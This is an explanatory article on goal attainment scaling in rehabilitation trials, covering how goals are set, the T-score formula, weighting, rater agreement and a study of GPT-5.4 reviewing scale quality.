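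This can happen without anyone cheating. A therapist who will treat the client has a stake in the goal being met, and so does a client who wants to please the therapist. A vague goal can also be easy to meet. Turner-Stokes and colleagues point out that any improvement would achieve the goal "to improve pain". Their more specific version requires pain below 4 out of 10, at rest and when someone else moves the arm, one month after an injection.

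In a trial, easy goals do less harm if both groups have them. If the treated group gets easier goals than the comparison group, a useless treatment would look effective. The simplest protection is to write all the scales before anyone knows who will get which treatment, so that therapists who set goals too cautiously do so for both groups.

Another protection is to have an outsider judge how difficult each goal is. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe several ways to do this. In a trial with autistic children, Ruble's group rated each goal from 1, for a skill very close to what the child could already do, to 3, for one the child could not do even with help, and compared the two groups' ratings. Palisano asked experts to predict which level on their scales infants with delayed movement would reach in three months. If the scales were well written, most predictions would be 0. Kiresuk, one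 of the inventors of GAS, suggested that two independent teams each write scales for the same clients, but few researchers have done this.

It also helps to check where the person starts on the scale. In a study of children with brain injuries, Krasny-Pacini's team wrote the scales two months before treatment started. Parents, teachers and school assistants scored the children just before it started, without knowing that treatment had not begun. If a child was already at 0, the team rewrote the scale with harder levels. If a child was at +1 or +2, the team dropped the goal, because either the child had reached it without treatment or the rater's enthusiasm had affected the score.

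Therapists can also check during treatment whether goals are too easy by writing control goals, which they don't work on. McDougall and King describe a study by Brown and colleagues of 24 children and young adults with severe disabilities. Each had three goals, and the researchers chose one at random as the control. During therapy sessions, participants improved more on the goals they were practising than on the control goals, which they would not have done if all the goals had been easy. At break time and at home there was no difference, so the benefit of practice had not clearly carried over into daily life.

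Some clinics offer a menu of ready-made goals. Turner-Stokes's group has one for common areas such as walking, pain and dressing. A menu makes goals clearer and easier to compare, but it doesn't show how hard a goal is for a particular client. Dressing in 20 minutes may be trivial for one person and impossible for another. Tennant has suggested a more ambitious version, a bank of scales whose difficulty researchers have already measured. But clients would have to choose from the scales in the bank, and few banks would have one for the Danish client who wanted to inspect the garden in the morning.

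Researchers can also use the average score to check whether goals were set at the right level. The T-score averages 50 if clients exceed their goals about as often as they fall short, so Turner-Stokes and colleagues treat a higher average as a sign of overcautious goals. In ULIS-II, their study of botulinum toxin for stiff arms after a stroke, 79.6% of 456 patients achieved their main goal and the average T-score was 52.0 (Turner-Stokes, Fheodoroff and Jacinto, 2013). They took this as evidence that the teams had set goals well.

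This check is limited because a high average could also mean that the treatment worked better than expected. An average of 50 shows only that the predictions were right on average, not that the goals were worth achieving. A team that set trivial goals and met each one exactly would also score 50. A later study with a more structured way of setting goals, *Assessing the effectiveness of upper limb spasticity management* (2021), had an average T-score of 49.8, and only 67.1% of its patients achieved their main goal. More precise goals may have been harder to meet, though the two studies also had different patients.

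The 2016 paper brings most of these protections together in 17 criteria for judging the scales in a trial.

| Purpose | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A goal that matters | Client takes part in choosing it; levels mark meaningful changes; trial reports which area of life it concerns; goal matches what the treatment is for |
| A well-built scale | Equal steps between levels; verified starting point; outside check on difficulty; clear deadline |
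| Consistent scoring | Agreement between raters; five precise levels; measurable performance; one dimension; same conditions at each assessment |
| Other safeguards | Trained writers; independent assessor; statistics suited to ranked scores; a sample scale in the publication |

Krasny-Pacini and colleagues say that most research fails to meet all 17 criteria. They offer the list as a starting point for discussion and had no evidence that scales meeting more of the criteria give more accurate results. The most doubtful requirement is that the steps between levels be equally difficult. On another of the child's scales, about walking downstairs, moving up one level means letting go of a carer's hand, and moving up another means managing without supervision. It is hard to see how anyone could show that these two changes are equally difficult.

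### How good are real scales?

Harpster and colleagues applied the 17 criteria to published trials in children's rehabilitation. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues report that the average trial met 4.7 of them. Only 20% of the studies mentioned any training in GAS, and fewer than 10% reported how well raters agreed on the scales in that study. Poor reporting must explain part of this, because a trial that trained its therapists but didn't say so would lose the point. But trials with better designs in other respects, such as random assignment, did not have better scales. So readers can't assume that a well-designed trial has good goal scores.

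The leaders of ULIS-II audited the goals while the study was still under way. The clinics could be expected to do well, because the organizers had chosen them for their record-keeping and every investigator had attended a GAS workshop. Three senior researchers read each patient's main goal without knowing which clinic it came from, and gave every clinic an overall rating. In the first round, which covered 345 goals, 40.3% of 67 clinics wrote goals clear enough to score, though some of those goals still needed interpretation. In the second round, which followed feedback and covered 438 goals, 46.8% of 79 clinics did.

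These percentages are for clinics, and a clinic with some clear goals and some vague ones could miss the standard, so they don't show that 60% of the goals were useless. The study used GAS-light, so each goal was one sentence and nobody wrote out five levels. Writing one clear sentence is easier than writing five levels, but more than half of these trained and selected clinics did not do it consistently. Typical failures were "elbow extension" and "to improve pain". Clinics with low ratings could revise the goals of patients who had not yet had their final assessment. Of the 37 that did, 21 improved their rating.

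Beginners can write reasonably good scales, but not all of them do. Alduraidi and colleagues reviewed scales written by five occupational therapy students who had learned about GAS in class and then had three hours of specific training. The students met 82.4% of the criteria on an 11-item checklist, ranging from 54.5% for the weakest student to 95.4% for the strongest. They had most trouble keeping to one dimension and naming an observable behaviour, the two skills that take up most of the written guides.

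If good scales need expert review and experts are scarce, a language model might do some of the reviewing. Chapman, Metcalfe and colleagues tested this in *Standardizing Personalized Outcome Assessment with Goal Attainment Scaling*, presented at a conference in November 2026. They all work for Ardea Outcomes, a company that sells GAS services, so they have an interest in the result. Four experts wrote 40 scales with deliberate faults, such as vague wording and overlapping levels. Two people then marked each scale pass or fail on each item of a 19-item checklist. They agreed on 92.2% of the 760 decisions, with a kappa of 0.68. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 marked the same scales 30 times and agreed on average with 84.5% of the decisions the people reached after settling their differences.

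Most items seem to have had the same answer, so the 84.5% is less impressive than its closeness to the human figure suggests. For 92.2% agreement to give a kappa of 0.68, chance agreement must have been about 76%, which would happen if both people passed roughly 86% of the items. In that case, a reviewer who passed everything without reading it would have matched the people about 86% of the time, slightly more often than GPT-5.4 did. The model may still have been useful, because it could have caught many real faults while also raising false alarms, whereas that reviewer would have caught no faults. The published summary doesn't give the numbers needed to tell. It does report that agreement varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, so a clinic that ran the check once could get a much better or worse review than the average suggests.

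People and the model disagreed mainly about whether goals were specific and measurable, which Chapman and colleagues attribute largely to ambiguity in the checklist. They also say the method needs testing on real goals before anyone uses it in a trial. The experts had invented all 40 scales, so there was no patient to ask whether a goal was too easy or whether they wanted it at all.

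## Can scores on different people's goals be added up and compared?

Goal attainment scaling gives Marta a separate rating for each of her goals. That is enough for her and her therapist, but a researcher comparing a hundred treated patients with a hundred untreated ones usually wants one number per patient. Most researchers use the T-score, which Kiresuk and Sherman proposed in 1968 along with the scales. The T-score is reasonable for comparing two randomized groups but poorly suited to comparing individuals.

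### The formula, step by step

$$T = 50 + \frac{10\sum w_i x_i}{\sqrt{(1-\rho)\sum w_i^2 + \rho\left(\sum w_i\right)^2}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the rating of goal $i$, from −2 to +2, and $w_i$ is that goal's weight. The correlation between a person's ratings on different goals is $\rho$, which researchers normally set at 0.3.

The top of the fraction adds up the weighted ratings. This total alone is hard to compare between patients, because five equally weighted goals can total anything from −10 to +10, while one goal can only range from −2 to +2. Kiresuk and Sherman therefore divided the total by its standard deviation, which measures how much such totals would typically vary between patients. They then multiplied by 10 and added 50 to make the result easier to read.

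To work out the standard deviation, they assumed that each rating averages 0 across similar patients and has a variance of 1. If any two of a person's ratings correlate at $\rho$, the variance of the weighted total is

$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum w_i x_i\right) = \sum w_i^2 + \rho\sum_{i \neq j} w_i w_j$$

The last sum runs over all pairs of different goals. Squaring the sum of the weights produces the same pairs plus the squared weights, so the last sum equals $\left(\sum w_i\right)^2 - \sum w_i^2$. Substituting this gives

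$$\operatorname{Var}\left(\sum w_i x_i\right) = (1-\rho)\sum w_i^2 + \rho\left(\sum w_i\right)^2$$

and the bottom of the fraction is the square root of that.

Suppose Marta scores 0 for walking, +1 for washing and dressing, and −1 for stairs, and the weights are 3, 2 and 1. Her weighted total is 0 + 2 − 1 = 1. The squared weights add up to 14, and the square of their sum is 36, so

$$T = 50 + \frac{10 \times 1}{\sqrt{0.7 \times 14 + 0.3 \times 36}} = 50 + \frac{10}{4.54} = 52.2$$

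With equal weights, the +1 and the −1 cancel out and her T-score is exactly 50.0.

### Do real ratings behave as the formula assumes?

Goal attainment scores often don have the standard deviation of 10 that the formula assumes. McGarrigle and Rockwood (2020), in *The responsiveness of goal attainment scaling using just one goal*, reanalysed two randomized trials, including one of specialist care for frail older people. After three months, patients who had help from a specialist team averaged 48.1, with a standard deviation of 6.7, and those with only their family doctor averaged 40.6, with a standard deviation of 5.6. The specialist group had improved by 8.0 points more than the other group, which was 1.29 standard deviations rather than the 0.8 that the formula implies.

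Kiresuk and Sherman expected some goals to be unrealistic. They argued that this would not spoil a randomized comparison, but advised caution in comparing T-scores over time or between programmes that set goals differently.

They also suggested that a correlation of 0.3 would usually do "without formal justification". The formula only needs the weighted average of the correlations between pairs of goals to be 0.3. Their derivation began with a separate correlation for each pair, but a patient with five goals has ten pairs, and nobody could realistically specify them all. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues think the true figure is often below 0.3, because patients can choose goals from unrelated parts of their lives. In cognitive rehabilitation, where learning to use a memory book may also help someone get organized, Malec found 0.44. Nobody can check the figure for Marta alone, because that would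 take many people with the same goals as hers, and the method exists because people's goals differ.

The choice of correlation affects the T-score more when the ratings are all positive or all negative than when they nearly cancel out. A patient who scores +1 on three equally weighted goals gets 67.3 if the correlation is 0, 63.7 if it is 0.3 and 62.6 if it is 0.44. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues say that the choice hardly affects the T-score, but their example is the child who scored −1 for eating mashed potatoes. That child also scored 0 for walking downstairs and +1 for packing a school bag, so the ratings nearly cancel out and the T-score will be close to 50 whatever the correlation.

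### Should some goals count for more?

Weights are meant to stop a trivial success from making up for an important failure. In the 1968 version, whoever set the goals also chose the weights, which Kiresuk and Sherman admitted was very subjective. They thought equal weights would lose little information unless someone had a clear preference. Only the ratios between weights matter, so weights of 1, 2 and 3 give the same T-score as 10, 20 and 30.

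In later guides, including *Goal attainment scaling (GAS) in rehabilitation* (2009), the patient judges how important each goal is and the clinician judges how difficult it is. *Practical considerations for goal attainment scaling during rehabilitation following acquired brain injury* (Ertzgaard, Ward and colleagues, 2011) describes rating both importance and difficulty from 1 (a little) to 3 (very). Clinicians who use both ratings usually multiply them, which gives each goal a weight from 1 to 9.

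This multiplication is hard to justify. It assumes that a "very" important goal matters exactly three times as much as one that matters "a little". It also gives an easy goal that Marta cares about deeply (3 × 1) the same weight as a hard goal she hardly cares about (1 × 3). And the expected level should already account for difficulty, since a therapist predicts less progress on a harder goal. If difficulty also increases the weight, falling short on a hard goal lowers the T-score more than falling short on an easy one, which seems backwards.

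Weights can noticeably change one child's score. The child's family gave most weight to the stairs and least to the school bag (4, 2 and 1), which lowered the T-score from 50.0 to 48.2. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues also tried weights of 10, 9 and 2, which lowered it to 45.7. They call these variations slight, and in a group average the variations would largely cancel out. But the gap between 50.0 and 45.7 is almost as large as the 4.5 points that separated the drug from the placebo in clinicians' ratings in the Alzheimer's trial.

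Combining scores without explicit weights still involves a judgment about how much each one counts. In draft guidance from 2023, the FDA, the US drug regulator, points out that any score combining several outcomes weights them somehow, even if it just takes an average. It asks companies to state and justify their weights.

### Are the steps between levels equal?

On the mashed-potato scale, going from −2 to −1 means finishing a bowl for the first time, while going from 0 to +1 means finishing it about four minutes faster. In the T-score, each counts as one point, the same as one point on somebody else's sleep scale. But the levels of a goal attainment scale are ordinal, which means they show which result is better but not by how much. Critics therefore object to adding, averaging or multiplying them.

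In 2007 Tennant used a simulation to estimate the error from treating ratings and weights as if their steps were equal. As Krasny-Pacini and colleagues describe it, 300 simulated patients had ten goals each, weighted for importance and difficulty. Tennant calculated their T-scores in the usual way, then again after converting the ratings and both kinds of weight to scales with equal steps. The conversion used the Rasch model, a statistical method that uses the pattern of many people's scores to estimate the distances between a scale's levels. For 14.7% of the patients, the two results differed by more than 10 points, enough to matter clinically. Errors were most likely for patients who started or finished near the top or bottom of the range.

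That is a serious error rate for a number that might go in someone's medical record. But it may overstate the error in unweighted T-scores, because some of the error could come from multiplying the ratings by importance and difficulty. The exercise also can't show how large the errors are for real patients, because the Rasch model needs many people to use the same scale, and a personal scale has only one user.

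Dunn, Stanley and colleagues (2021), in *The Goal Attainment Scaling Method Is Robust to Violations of Normality*, reached a more reassuring result for trials. They work for Ardea Outcomes, which sells GAS services. They simulated trials with 40 to 80 patients and one to five goals each, running each combination of settings a thousand times. They spaced the levels in some trials so that middling results were the most common, as the formula assumes, and in others so that all five levels were about equally common. For most combinations, the chance of detecting a real treatment effect differed by less than one percentage point between the two spacings. When the effect was large, the second spacing made it look slightly smaller than it was.

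The two simulations don't really conflict, because Tennant looked at the scores of individual patients, while Dunn and colleagues looked at differences between groups, where many individual errors average out. However, Dunn and colleagues only compared two regular ways of spacing the levels. Real scales are probably more uneven, and a treatment could help most where the steps between levels are smallest.

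Krasny-Pacini and colleagues recommend abandoning the T-score. They prefer to take the median of each patient's ratings and analyse the medians with rank tests, which use the order of the results instead of their exact values. MacKay suggested this approach, and Steenbeek's group used it in a study of botulinum toxin. It avoids the multiplication but loses information. For example, a patient with ratings of −2, −2, 0, 0 and 0 has the same median as one with 0, 0, 0, +2 and +2. Steenbeek's group used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks changes by size, so their analysis still depends on the assumption that a two-level gain on one scale is bigger than a one-level gain on another. Rank tests also can't show that a +1 for walking is worth as much as a +1 for sleep.

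Malec defended using ordinary statistics on T-scores because the scores correlated about equally well with other measures whether the calculation used their values or only their ranks. Krasny-Pacini and colleagues reasonably reply that this doesn't show the T-score is valid. Two ways of calculating a correlation can agree even if both start from a flawed score.

The simplest alternative is to report each goal separately. Marta then sees that she met her goal for walking, did better than expected with dressing and fell short on the stairs, which is more useful to her than a combined score of 52.2. A trial can report both. *AbobotulinumtoxinA (Dysport®) Improves Function According to Goal Attainment in Children* analyses individual goals as well as overall T-scores from a trial in children with cerebral palsy.

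### Does the number of goals matter?

The formula makes patients with different numbers of goals comparable only in a narrow statistical sense. The table shows the T-scores of patients who get the same rating on every goal, with all goals weighted equally.

| Number of goals | All −2 | All −1 | All 0 | All +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 60.0 |
| 2 | 25.2 | 37.6 | 50.0 | 62.4 |
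| 3 | 22.6 | 36.3 | 50.0 | 63.7 |
| 5 | 19.8 | 34.9 | 50.0 | 65.1 |

Beating expectations on five goals is rarer than beating them on one, so it produces a more extreme score. Someone who rises from −2 to 0 on a single goal gains 20 points, while someone who makes the same progress on each of five goals gains 30. As a result, if one group in a study has more goals per person than the other, it may appear to improve more even when it hasn't.

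In *Exploring the responsiveness of goal attainment scaling*, McGarrigle, Roberts and colleagues (2019) followed 40 people with haemophilia, an inherited bleeding disorder. They encouraged everyone to set three goals, but half set one and half set two. Over 12 weeks, clinician-rated T-scores rose by 14.0 points for people with one goal and 17.8 for people with two. Converted back into levels, the gains were 1.40 and 1.44 per goal, so nearly all of the difference in T-scores came from the formula.

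Having more goals per patient can still make a trial more sensitive. McGarrigle and Rockwood tested this by recalculating the results of their two trials with one goal per patient. They measured responsiveness as the difference between the groups' average changes, divided by the standard deviation of the changes.

| Trial and rating | Several goals | One goal |
|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's drug, clinicians' ratings | 0.48 | 0.29 |
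| Alzheimer's drug, patients' or carers' ratings | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Specialist care, goals about outcomes of care | 1.29 | 0.89 |
| Specialist care, all goals | 1.52 | 0.75 |

With one goal, the drug trial no longer showed a statistically significant effect in the clinicians' ratings. Patients' and carers' ratings had not shown one even with several goals. The care trial showed a clear effect with one goal or several, perhaps because patients chose their goals from a list of 42 problems identified by the same kind of assessment that guided the specialist care. Patients also knew which care they were getting, which may have made the effects look larger.

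These results do not show what would happen if patients set only one goal from the start. Nearly all of them had set several, and the researchers then ignored all but one of each patient's goals. In the care trial they picked the goal to keep at random, so it may not have been the one the patient cared about most.

The assumptions behind the T-score suggest how much extra goals should help. If a treatment improves all $n$ goals equally, responsiveness should increase by a factor of

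$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}}$$

If the correlation between goals is 0.3, a score based on three goals is 1.37 times as responsive as a score based on one, and a score based on five is 1.51 times as responsive. The ratio can't exceed 1.83 however many goals a patient sets, because correlated goals partly repeat the same information. For goals about outcomes of care, the observed ratio was 1.45, which fits reasonably well.

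But extra goals can also make a trial less sensitive. A drug that improves attention, for example, may do little for someone's ability to cook dinner. If a treatment affects only one of three goals, the other two add noise and cut responsiveness to less than half of what that one goal would have shown alone.

Urach, Gaasterland and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical analysis of Goal Attainment Scaling endpoints in randomised trials*, studied these trade-offs with simulated trials. They gave each simulated patient a hidden result for each goal, then sorted the results into five levels. They varied the number of goals, how strongly results correlated between goals, and the cut-off points between levels. In slides about the work, Gaasterland concludes that adding goals "is not always worthwhile" and lists cross-over trials, in which each patient tries both treatments in turn, as unsuitable for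 Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS). A patient who reaches a goal during the first treatment starts the second from a different point, so the original scale no longer fits.

A trial can avoid unequal numbers of goals by setting the same number for everyone. In the trial reported in *Goal Attainment Among Older Adults With Ischemic Heart Disease*, each participant set a single goal before randomization. It is often impossible to tell what other trials did. *A Review of Goal Attainment Scaling Implementation and Reporting in Clinical Trials*, presented by George, Sevinc and colleagues in November 2026, found 296 eligible trials registered over ten years, 115 of which used GAS as a primary outcome. Of the 296, 135 started after the FDA published its draft guidance. Only 19 of those had documents to review, and only five of the 19 recommended a number of goals.

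### What does a T-score of 50 mean?

A T-score of 50 means that, on balance, the results matched the forecast. A patient can score 50 without meeting every goal, as Marta did when she got 50.0 with equal weights despite falling short on the stairs. The score also doesn't measure how well she can walk, since someone who managed five metres after a severe stroke would score 50 too if that was the expected level.

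This allows people with very different abilities to share a scale, but it also makes the score depend on how accurately whoever set the goal predicted the patient's performance. Suppose Marta could walk 100 metres at the start and can now walk 250. If her therapist had expected 200 metres and set levels 50 metres apart, she scores +1, which gives a T-score of 60 for this goal. If her therapist had expected 300 metres and set levels 100 metres apart, she scores −1, a T-score of 40, because she has passed 200 metres but not reached 300.

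Measuring her change from the start doesn't solve the problem. Both therapists put 100 metres at −2, a T-score of 30, so the same walk counts as a gain of 30 points with one and 10 with the other. Ertzgaard and colleagues report that a gain of at least 10 points identified patients whose clinicians thought they had responded to treatment, with a sensitivity above 90% and a specificity above 85%. But reaching that threshold takes one level with a single goal and more than three levels in total with five equally weighted goals.

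Different starting points add to the problem. The Alzheimer's trial started patients at 0 and the care trial nearly always at −1, so a later T-score of 50 meant no overall change in the first trial and reaching the expected level in the second. Comparing the two trials' averages would make no sense.

For this reason, Mitroiu, Oude Rengerink and colleagues (2018), in *Applicability and added value of novel methods to improve drug development*, consider GAS interpretable only in a randomized controlled trial. If the goals are set before randomization, neither group should have easier ones, so a difference in average T-scores is evidence that the treatment worked. An average of 55 across a clinic's patients or an assistant's tasks could just mean that the goals were easy, because there is no randomized comparison group.

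Mitroiu and colleagues add that even a real difference between groups is hard to translate into a benefit for patients. The Alzheimer's patients on the drug finished 4.5 points ahead of those on placebo in the clinicians' ratings, but nobody can tell from that number whether they were remembering more, less agitated or better at getting dressed. The FDA therefore recommends also measuring the same set of outcomes in every patient, whatever goals each has chosen.

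## Whose rating should count?

A T-score is only as good as the ratings used to calculate it, and the formula is the same whoever supplies them. Six weeks after Marta's therapist writes the walking scale, at least four people could say which level she has reached.

Only Marta was there for every walk. She knows whether she got to the shop, how tired she was afterwards and whether it was worth it, but she may misjudge distances, and she may not want to disappoint a therapist she likes. The therapist has watched her walk several times a week and remembers what the goal was meant to cover, but also has a stake in the treatment having worked. Marta's daughter sees what happens on an ordinary day at home, though her answer may partly reflect how much of the shopping she still has to do herself. An independent assessor has the least reason to prefer one answer, because they did not treat Marta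 and, in a trial, don't know which treatment she received. But they also have the least information, because they see her for perhaps an hour, in a building with no shop.

Trials usually want the independent assessor, so it matters whether a stranger can score someone's personal goals at all.

### The therapist and the stranger

*Agreement between Two Different Scoring Procedures for Goal Attainment Scaling is Low* (Bovend'Eerdt, Dawes and colleagues, 2011) compared therapists' ratings with an assessor's for 29 hospital patients, all but two of whom had had a stroke. The patients were in a trial of motor imagery, in which people rehearse movements in their heads. After a one-hour workshop, their physiotherapists and occupational therapists wrote scales for up to four goals per patient, 112 in all. Six weeks later, the therapists scored the goals from what they had seen during treatment. Within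 24 hours of that, an assessor who didn't know the therapists' ratings scored the same goals.

The assessor had met the patient only once, at the start, and was not allowed to consult the therapists or other clinical staff. Where possible, the assessor asked the patient to perform the activity. Otherwise the assessor interviewed the patient. The interview began with an open question, such as how the patient gets from the wheelchair to the toilet, and then moved to details. For the goal "walk outdoors safely", the assessor would ask whether the patient crossed the street alone or needed help with kerbs.

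The therapists' and assessors' average T-scores were close, at 52.0 and 53.5, but their scores for individual patients were often far apart. The limits of agreement were −1.52 ± 24.54 points, so a therapist's score could easily be 26 points below the assessor's or 23 points above it. For a patient with four equally weighted goals, 24.54 points is a total difference of nearly seven levels, such as two levels on each of three goals and almost one on the fourth. If the two sets of scores had been unrelated but just as spread out, the limits would have been about ±30.

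The intraclass correlation was 0.478. Even this is flattering, because Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues used the form of the statistic that describes the average of both raters' scores. For a single rater's score, which is what a trial would normally use, it works out at

$$\frac{0.478}{2 - 0.478} \approx 0.31$$

That figure is imprecise because it comes from only 29 patients, but the data don't fit well with a true value much above 0.6. Even 0.6 would be below the usual threshold of 0.70.

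Perhaps more surprisingly, there was no systematic bias. Therapists who flattered their own work should have given higher scores than the assessors, but theirs were 1.5 points lower. A sample this small could hide an inflation of about three points, but probably not a large one. However, this comparison pools all the patients. Therapists could have produced the same average by being generous to patients in one arm of the trial and strict with those in the other, which is the bias that masked assessors are meant to prevent.

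Random disagreement harms a trial less than bias does, but it still makes the trial less sensitive. If both raters were equally prone to error, a trial with a reliability of 0.31 would need about three times as many patients as one with perfectly reliable scores. In a single patient's score, the errors can't average out.

Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues think the therapists and assessors disagreed so much because the assessors knew less. They doubt that it was a matter of skill, because the two groups had similar experience and training. An assessor could not safely ask some patients to climb stairs or make a hot drink, and might not have had a kettle. Nor could an assessor watch a man use an alphabet chart to talk to his partner if the partner wasn't there. For goals like these the assessor had only the patient's account, and some patients had trouble remembering or explaining things.

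The therapists also knew more about the goals than they had written down. If Marta's scale read only "walks to the shop", her therapist would remember whether stopping for a rest was supposed to count, but a stranger would have to guess.

These explanations are plausible, but Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues had no data to test them. They also didn't compare two therapists or two assessors with each other, so some of the disagreement may be what any two raters would show. Nothing in the results indicates that the therapists were right.

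They advise that standard measures may remain the best choice for hospital inpatients, since 80 of the 112 goals concerned mobility or personal care, which such measures already cover. But the evidence for standard measures also has gaps. Pike, Cusick and colleagues (2021), in *Psychometric properties of measures of upper limb activity performance in adults*, reviewed 149 articles on 22 measures used in neurological rehabilitation and found weaknesses or missing evidence for every one.

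### Apples and pears

Turner-Stokes (2011) called this a comparison of "apples and pears" in a commentary in the same issue, *Goal Attainment Scaling and its relationship with standardized outcome measures*. She sees goal attainment scaling as a joint judgment in which the patient and the treating team have equal weight. On that view, an assessor who is not allowed to speak to the team is using a different method, so low agreement shows nothing about the reliability of the original one.

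Her argument explains the result well but leaves trials with a problem, which she suggests several ways to get round. A drug trial can keep the patient, the team and the assessor unaware of who is getting the drug, so the team can do the rating. For treatments that can't be disguised, such as physiotherapy, she would use goal attainment scaling to support standard measures applied by a masked assessor. The team could also give an assessor some information, though this might reveal which treatment the patient had. Or therapists could define the levels using standard scales, such as a pain rating from 0 to 10. This would probably raise agreement a good deal, but for pain the assessor would mostly be copying down the patient's own rating.

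The choice of rater matters even when raters don't know who received the treatment. In the Alzheimer's drug trial, clinicians and patients or carers reported similar gains for patients on the drug (4.8 and 4.2 T-score points). For patients on placebo, clinicians reported a gain of 0.9 points, while patients or carers reported 2.3. That larger placebo gain is the main reason only the clinicians' ratings showed a significant effect. Patients and carers may have been more hopeful, or they may have noticed real improvements that clinicians missed. With about 65 patients in each group, chance could also account for much of the gap.

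Turner-Stokes, whose centre trains people in goal attainment scaling, adds that raters agree well when they use the same method. Gaasterland and colleagues found 12 studies of agreement, and most support her. The table compares four of them, by Brown, Steenbeek, Palisano and Rockwood, with the Oxford result.

| Study | Who rated | Cases | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bovend'Eerdt and colleagues | Treating therapists and a masked assessor | 29 patients | ICC 0.478 |
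| Brown, 1998 | Treating therapist and independent raters | 24 people, 360 ratings | Correlation 0.84 |
| Steenbeek, 2005 | Physiotherapist and a rater using video | 33 goals | Kappa 0.63 |
| Palisano, 1993 | Two raters scoring simultaneously | 16 goals | Kappa 0.75 |
| Rockwood, 1993 | Primary nurse and multidisciplinary team | 45 patients | ICC 0.91 |

The statistics differ, so the numbers are not directly comparable, and the procedures differ too. Palisano's raters scored the goals at the same time. Rockwood's nurse and team were looking after the same patients and had presumably read the same notes and talked to each other. High agreement in these conditions shows that people read the scale in the same way, but not that they would agree with somebody who had gathered the evidence separately, as the Oxford assessors had to.

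Brown's study is harder to explain away, because the raters were independent of the therapist. Its 24 people had three goals each, so the 360 ratings average five per goal, which suggests the behaviour was easy to watch repeatedly, unlike a conversation with a partner at home. The study also reports an ICC of 1.00, which must be an error or some other statistic, since the ICC for two raters can't be much higher than the correlation between them. That correlation was 0.84, which still allows a lot of disagreement. In a 1978 study by Woodward that found the same correlation, only 33% of paired scores were identical and 22% were more than one level apart.

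Raters can also share so much information that a second rating adds almost nothing. *A new psychosocial goal-setting and manualised support intervention for independence in dementia* (Yilmaz, Vickerstaff and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 302 pairs of people with dementia and family carers. Some pairs received a year of coaching on their goals, and the rest received ordinary care. The carers, who knew their group, scored the goals. Researchers who did not know the pair's group also scored them, and recorded their ratings before hearing the carer's.

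After 18 months, the coached group was ahead by 11.8 points in the carers' ratings and 12.0 in the researchers'. After 24 months, the figures were 8.7 and 8.9. Yilmaz and colleagues point out that the researchers based their ratings on what the carers told them, so this agreement isn't independent confirmation. A carer who had spent a year working on a goal might describe progress more hopefully, and a masked researcher's score would then reflect that. The carers' ratings of quality of life did not differ significantly between the groups. That doesn't prove the goal ratings were inflated, because a general questionnaire can easily miss the particular thing a family was working on.

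A trial needs a source of evidence that is both independent and well informed. The Oxford assessors were independent but poorly informed, and the dementia researchers had the opposite problem.

### Asking or watching

An assessor can watch the person do the activity instead of asking about it. Bard-Pondarré and colleagues treat these as two fundamentally different kinds of goal attainment scaling. In an interview, patients can report effects in their daily lives that no test would pick up, and the rating takes little time. When an assessor scores an observed performance, the patient helps choose the goal but has no say in the score. Observation is more objective, but doing it reliably takes a lot of time, and it may miss how the person manages at home. The Oxford assessors used both methods, depending on the goal and the patient, so their total scores mix the two.

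Krajenbrink, Lust and colleagues (2022), in *Benefits of an Intensive Individual CO-OP Intervention in a Group Setting*, used both methods on the same activities but kept the scores separate. They studied 18 children aged 8 to 16 with developmental coordination disorder, which makes it hard to learn movements such as tying shoelaces or climbing a rope. Each child chose four goals with a parent and a therapist. Therapists worked on three during a five-day programme. Parents later practised the fourth with their child at home for eight weeks, with weekly online help from a therapist.

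Children and parents separately rated each activity on the COPM. An independent rater scored videos of the activities from 1 to 10 on the Performance Quality Rating Scale, without knowing whether each video was filmed before or after the programme.

The children, the parents and the video rater all recorded a significant improvement on the three goals that therapists had worked on. By their own ratings, 17 of the 18 children improved by at least two points on at least one goal, but the video rater saw a gain that large in only 11 of 17.

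For the fourth goal, only the parents' ratings rose significantly after the coaching. Eight of 15 parents reported a gain of at least two points in performance, as did six of 17 children. Video scores showed a gain that large for four of the 12 children filmed working on the goal. The parents had done the coaching, so they may have wanted to see results. They had also watched eight weeks of attempts, while each video showed a single attempt. The groups were small, and half of the 12 filmed children lacked at least one video score, so the results don't show which explanation is right.

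Differences like these are common. In a test of the Performance Quality Rating Scale, observers rated videos of stroke survivors and of children with the same coordination disorder, and agreed fairly well with one another. They agreed more closely when they used score descriptions written for each activity (ICCs of 0.83 to 0.93) than when they used general ones (0.71 to 0.77). But their ratings had only low to moderate correlations with clients' own COPM ratings.

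Raters may disagree partly because they use the same numbers to answer different questions. Thirteen Dutch families of children with mitochondrial disorders filmed 65 everyday activities. The families first agreed with a researcher on what would count as a satisfactory performance. Therapists scored the videos against that standard, and parents rated the same activities on the COPM. When the researchers sorted both sets of scores into inadequate, sufficient and good, the two sets agreed hardly more often than expected by chance (kappa 0.06).

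The cut-offs probably made this look worse than it was. The parents' average rating of 7.1 out of 10 counted as good, while the therapists' average of 60% counted only as sufficient. But the parents' remarks showed that many were comparing their child with other children, even though the researcher had asked them to use the agreed standard. One gave a low mark because her daughter didn't do the activity the way her peers did, which is reasonable for a parent to care about but isn't what the therapists were scoring.

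The two kinds of rating may agree better about change. In a later part of the same research, eight of nine activities improved on both measures and the ninth improved on neither, though nine activities are too few to rely on. A parent who always compares her daughter with other children will give low marks before and after therapy, but the difference between those marks can still show whether her daughter improved.

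### When people can't judge their own performance

Some people cannot accurately describe what they do. Someone whose brain injury affects memory may forget how often a carer had to step in, and someone with limited awareness may never have noticed. The usual remedy is to ask a relative.

A 2007 study by Jenkinson and colleagues compared the COPM ratings of 34 people with acquired brain injury with ratings by their relatives. According to Shirley Ryan AbilityLab's summary of the study, the average performance ratings were almost the same, at 4.62 from the people themselves and 4.49 from their relatives. The average satisfaction ratings were 4.24 and 5.01, respectively, but the difference was not statistically significant.

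Matching averages are only weak evidence that individual participants rated themselves accurately. The averages would still match if half of the participants overrated themselves by three points and half underrated themselves by three. Also, a man who hasn't noticed that he leaves the stove on won't name cooking as a problem in the COPM interview, so he won't give a rating of it to compare with his wife's.

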